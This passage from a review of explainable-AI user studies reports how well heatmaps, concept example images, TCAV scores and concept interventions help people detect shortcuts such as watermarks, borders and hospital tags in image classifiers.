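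Heatmaps also helped people predict a leaf classifier's answers, though less. On a set of ImageNet pictures, half of which the classifier had mislabelled, none of the six heatmap methods did noticeably better than no explanation when results were averaged over the rounds. Colin and colleagues found that heatmaps tended to fail when it was hard to see what the classifier had used in the highlighted area. Their study didn't test concept images.

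### Example images for a shortcut that people know about

Achtibat and colleagues did show example images. They trained two ImageNet classifiers, one of which learned to use a thick black border around the picture. Participants saw explanations for pictures with this border and had to say whether it had affected the prediction. The border was visible with both classifiers, so participants couldn't answer from its presence alone.

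One group saw the heatmaps and example images that concept relevance propagation produces for each concept. Each of four other groups saw ordinary heatmaps from a single method. Each group had 25 people, and participants didn't need to know anything about AI. The table includes the best and worst heatmap methods.

| Display | Said the border mattered when it did | Said it didn't matter when it didn't |
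|---|---|---|
| Concept heatmaps with example images | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM heatmaps | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated-gradients heatmaps | 53.7% | 49.7% |

People with example images were better at both parts of the task, so they weren't just more inclined to blame the border. They still blamed it in 27% of the cases where it had no effect, compared with 47% for people with Grad-CAM.

This is good evidence that a display with example images can expose a shortcut. It is unclear how much the images contributed, because the same group also saw separate heatmaps for each concept, and masks hid the parts of the example images that were irrelevant to that concept. No group saw plain example images. Participants also knew which shortcut to look for, and Achtibat and colleagues say future studies should test the effect of this knowledge.

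People's impressions of a display did not reliably reflect how well it worked. The group with example images found its explanations the least clear. The integrated-gradients group was the most confident, at about 77%, although it hardly did better than guessing.

### Shortcuts that viewers don't suspect

A person checking a classifier often doesn't know which shortcut to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this situation with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. The researchers told only one of two groups about possible shortcuts. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each of several dog breed classifiers for use. Some of the classifiers were sound, and others depended on a planted shortcut.

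The displays included heatmaps, TCAV scores for named concepts, and training images. The program ranked the training images by influence rather than selecting nearest neighbours. Influence estimates how much the classifier's error on a picture would change if a given training image had counted for more in training. The table shows the median ratings.

| Display | Sound classifier, viewers not told | Classifier with shortcut, viewers not told | Sound classifier, viewers told | Classifier with shortcut, viewers told |
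|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Among people who saw training images, the median was 3 in every case. They were more sceptical than people who saw only predictions and hadn't been told about shortcuts, but they were as sceptical of the sound classifier as of the one with the shortcut. Only the group that knew about possible shortcuts and saw TCAV scores clearly rejected the classifier with the shortcut.

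Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations worked for viewers who hadn't been told about the shortcut. This is a little too harsh for the heatmaps and TCAV scores, since these viewers gave the classifier with the shortcut a median rating of 3, one point lower than the sound one. But a 3 is still far from a rejection, and a median on a five-point scale can hide much of the variation in ratings. The ratings may also miss some viewers who noticed the shortcut. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) report in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* that people in their pilot studies considered a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased.

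The researchers also examined the explanations computationally, using dog pictures and X-rays of hands and knees. In one case, they added a hospital's tag to the hand X-rays of children before puberty, and the classifier learned to recognise this age group by the tag. Many of the influential training images for an X-ray with the tag will also have it, but if the X-ray has no tag, the images give a person no sign of the shortcut. A statistical test on how often the top-ranked images belonged to the right class then found no difference between the sound classifier and the one with the shortcut.

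The same limitation applies to concept images. If a railway classifier has linked danger to a signal box, the five similar images are most likely to reveal this when the classified image contains a signal box. A viewer who checks only photographs without one may find nothing wrong, so people would have to look at explanations for many different pictures to find an unknown shortcut.

For X-rays with the tag, the top-ranked training images belonged to the right class more often when the classifier relied on the tag, as expected, since all the tagged training images came from one class. Adebayo and colleagues warn that such agreement can create false confidence. A viewer who takes matching labels as a good sign would be reassured by a classifier that relies on the tag.

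### Features that occupy the same place

Sixt and colleagues tested concept images with 240 people, using a classifier that relied on several features at once. The classifier distinguished two kinds of computer-generated animal, each made of eight blocks. The real difference between them was whether one pair of legs was shifted inwards or outwards along the body, but the researchers also made colour and block shape partly correlated with the class.

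The researchers changed one property of the pictures at a time to find out which properties the trained network used. Moving the legs changed the network's answer for 41.7% of the pictures, changing the colour for 7.1% and changing the shape for 3.9%. Changing the background altered 2.6% of the answers, but in no consistent direction, so the researchers counted it as irrelevant, along with the animals' posture.

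Each participant saw one of three displays, all explaining the network as a whole rather than a single decision. The simplest was a grid of 50 pictures in five columns, ordered from those the network confidently classified as one kind of animal to those it confidently classified as the other. The second showed pictures that gradually changed until the network classified them differently. The third showed automatically discovered concepts as rows of example images with highlighted regions. Participants then judged whether each property was relevant to the network, so guessing would give 50% correct. The table shows the share of correct judgements among the 192 people in the final analysis.

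| Display | Overall | Leg position | Colour | Block shape | Background | Posture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid of pictures | 80.8% | 85.9% | 59.2% | 93.0% | 95.8% | 70.4% |
| Gradually changing pictures | 84.5% | 100% | 82.3% | 90.3% | 79.0% | 71.0% |
| Concepts as example images | 32.2% | 45.8% | 32.2% | 32.2% | 18.6% | 32.2% |

The concept images seem to have misled people, who did worse than guessing on every property. About two thirds wrongly thought colour was irrelevant, and 81% wrongly thought the background was relevant. The second error is understandable, since the background changed nearly as many answers as block shape, which counted as relevant.

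Participants' written answers help explain the poor result. Many expected a relevant feature to be highlighted completely and in every image. But the highlighting often covered the whole animal, so it didn't separate the animal's colour, shape and posture. One participant complained that if the legs mattered, the system should have highlighted only the legs and the nearest part of the spine.

The failure may be partly due to the concepts. The researchers chose the five most closely related to the network's score, but the correlations were only 0.21 to 0.34, so even a perfect viewer might have learned little from them. The study therefore shows that one method of finding concepts failed on a difficult dataset, not that people can't use example images. But other displays should have to do at least as well as the grid, because it required no explanation method.

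How people reason about examples also matters. In all three groups, some participants expected every picture to fit a rule, so they concluded that colour was irrelevant after seeing a few blue animals of each kind. Most of these people missed the colour bias. Others reasoned that one kind was blue more often, which is the right approach when a feature only makes one kind more likely.

### Which shortcuts are easy to find

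The easiest shortcuts to find are separate things that fit in a small patch and obviously have nothing to do with the class. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) describes a natural example, in which networks trained on photographs of faces tended to label people wearing neckties as not smiling. Heatmaps from concept relevance propagation drew the researchers' attention to the tie. A tie occupies its own area of the picture, and people can tell without special training that it doesn't affect a smile.

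Achtibat and colleagues found another natural shortcut in a standard ImageNet network, which relied partly on a faint watermark to recognise safes. The images that most strongly activated the units involved suggested that these units respond to white strokes. The images in which the units contributed most to a prediction showed more specifically that the network used them to detect writing. One of these units also helped the network recognise whistles, mops and can openers, because many pictures of these objects had similar watermarks.

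The same unit helped the network recognise a puma by its whiskers and a spider's web by its threads, which are legitimate features to use. A viewer would need to see examples from the class in question to know whether the unit was being used as a shortcut. They would probably also need a heatmap, because the watermarks are hard to see. Even when a shortcut is confirmed, the network may not depend on it. The network could still recognise the safe after the researchers switched off the 20 units most relevant to the watermark.

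Specialists made these discoveries, so they show what the displays can reveal but not how often an ordinary viewer would notice it. Automatic methods can also miss a shortcut before anyone looks at their output. Adebayo and colleagues found that the segmentation step of ACE isolated the hospital tag in only a quarter of the pictures and didn't work for a striped pattern or a blurred background. If segmentation never isolates a shortcut, ACE can't show it as a separate set of snippets.

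Shortcuts that cover a whole scene are harder to predict. Heatmaps helped people find the snow behind the huskies because the highlighted area was plainly not the animal. Blur is harder to find because it has no outline and changes the look of whatever is there. Adebayo and colleagues scored how closely heatmaps matched a shortcut's true location, with 1 being a perfect match. Heatmaps scored 0.47 to 0.88 for the tag but 0.13 to 0.35 for the blur. TCAV also struggled to detect the blur, even when the researchers tested for it specifically.

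A highlighted tag doesn't prove that the classifier uses a shortcut either. When the classifier ignored the tag, the heatmaps still resembled the map expected for a classifier that relied on it, with scores between 0.41 and 0.81. This may be one reason people in the border experiment so often blamed a border that had no effect.

Relations are a different problem because they don't belong to any one patch. Separate snippets of a person and a rail don't show how far apart the two are. Leg position in the study by Sixt and colleagues was a relation, and people recognised its relevance far less often from concept images than from the grid. But the network was supposed to use leg position, and participants had learned about it in advance. None of these studies planted a relation as a shortcut, so we don't know whether people would find one.

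The question participants were asked probably matters too. Achtibat and colleagues asked people directly about the border, while participants in the simulated railway experiment only gave the AI an overall rating.

### Correcting named concepts

With a concept bottleneck model, a person can change the value of a named concept and see how the model's answer changes. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 104 lay people playing blackjack and 12 doctors diagnosing skin conditions. The screens showed concept names and values, sometimes with heatmaps, but no example images.

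In the blackjack study, a network suggested moves from pictures of the cards. One version was 98.9% accurate. The researchers deliberately weakened another by training it on cards whose aces and sevens had a different design from those in the game, which reduced its accuracy to 81.3%. The weakened network failed because it had tied a card's value too closely to its appearance, as can happen when a classifier learns a shortcut.

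| Network | Display | Moves that agreed with the network | Best move chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Suggested move only | 79.8% | 84.6% |
| Accurate | With concepts | 84.5% | 91.0% |
| Weakened | Suggested move only | 70.4% | 78.1% |
| Weakened | With concepts | 73.9% | 81.4% |

Seeing the concepts raised both people's agreement with the network (p = 0.036) and their share of best moves (p = 0.042). The evidence is modest because each group had 13 people and the tests were one-tailed, meaning they could only detect a change in the expected direction. Letting people change the concepts did not significantly improve their moves any further (p = 0.27). When people did change them, they agreed with the network more often (86.7% compared with 77.1%).

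Furby and colleagues treat agreement as a sign of trust and interpretability, but it can also indicate overreliance. Someone who understands the network well might agree with it less, because they can tell when it is wrong. The doctors' results are also hard to interpret. They initially agreed with the AI on 65.6% of the pictures for which they changed a concept and 81.8% of the others. The AI classified 70% of the pictures correctly, so Furby and colleagues suggest that changing concepts helped doctors trust it about as much as it deserved. But doctors may have changed concepts when they already disagreed with it.

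People did notice wrong concept values. In blackjack, they made fewer changes over time when the network had read the cards correctly, but kept making about two per hand when it hadn't. People can see from the concept values that the network has misread an ace, but not why. A row of training images in which every ace had the same unusual design might reveal the cause, but the study didn't test this.

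### Difficulties in testing explanations on people

Researchers never test most new explanation methods this way. Stefanowski cites one review in which 97% of the papers said that explanations serve users, although most included no user study. When researchers do involve people, they often ask which explanation participants like rather than testing whether it helps them find a fault.

Stefanowski describes a survey by Zofia Frackowiak in which 148 respondents saw photographs of ten well-known animals, with up to six explanations each, and chose up to two they considered best. The explanations came from ACE, ProtoPNet and the heatmap method RISE. ProtoPNet received 1,045 points, ACE 763 and RISE 643. All three appeared as highlighted regions of the photograph, so the survey didn't measure how people judge ProtoPNet's matching training images.

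Respondents had also said which body parts they considered important for recognising each animal. Their favourite explanations often highlighted these parts, such as an elephant's trunk or a zebra's stripes. This is a serious problem for preference surveys. If a classifier recognises elephants by the dry grass around them, a faithful explanation will highlight the grass, but people may prefer a misleading explanation that highlights the trunk.

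Researchers also disagree about how much to tidy up the displays. The different graphical formats confused people in Frackowiak's pilot tests, so she converted them all to one style. Colin and colleagues object to simplifying explanations for a test, because an explanation can fail by being hard to read. A uniform style makes it easier to compare what the methods highlight, but people who use the original software will still have to read its original display.
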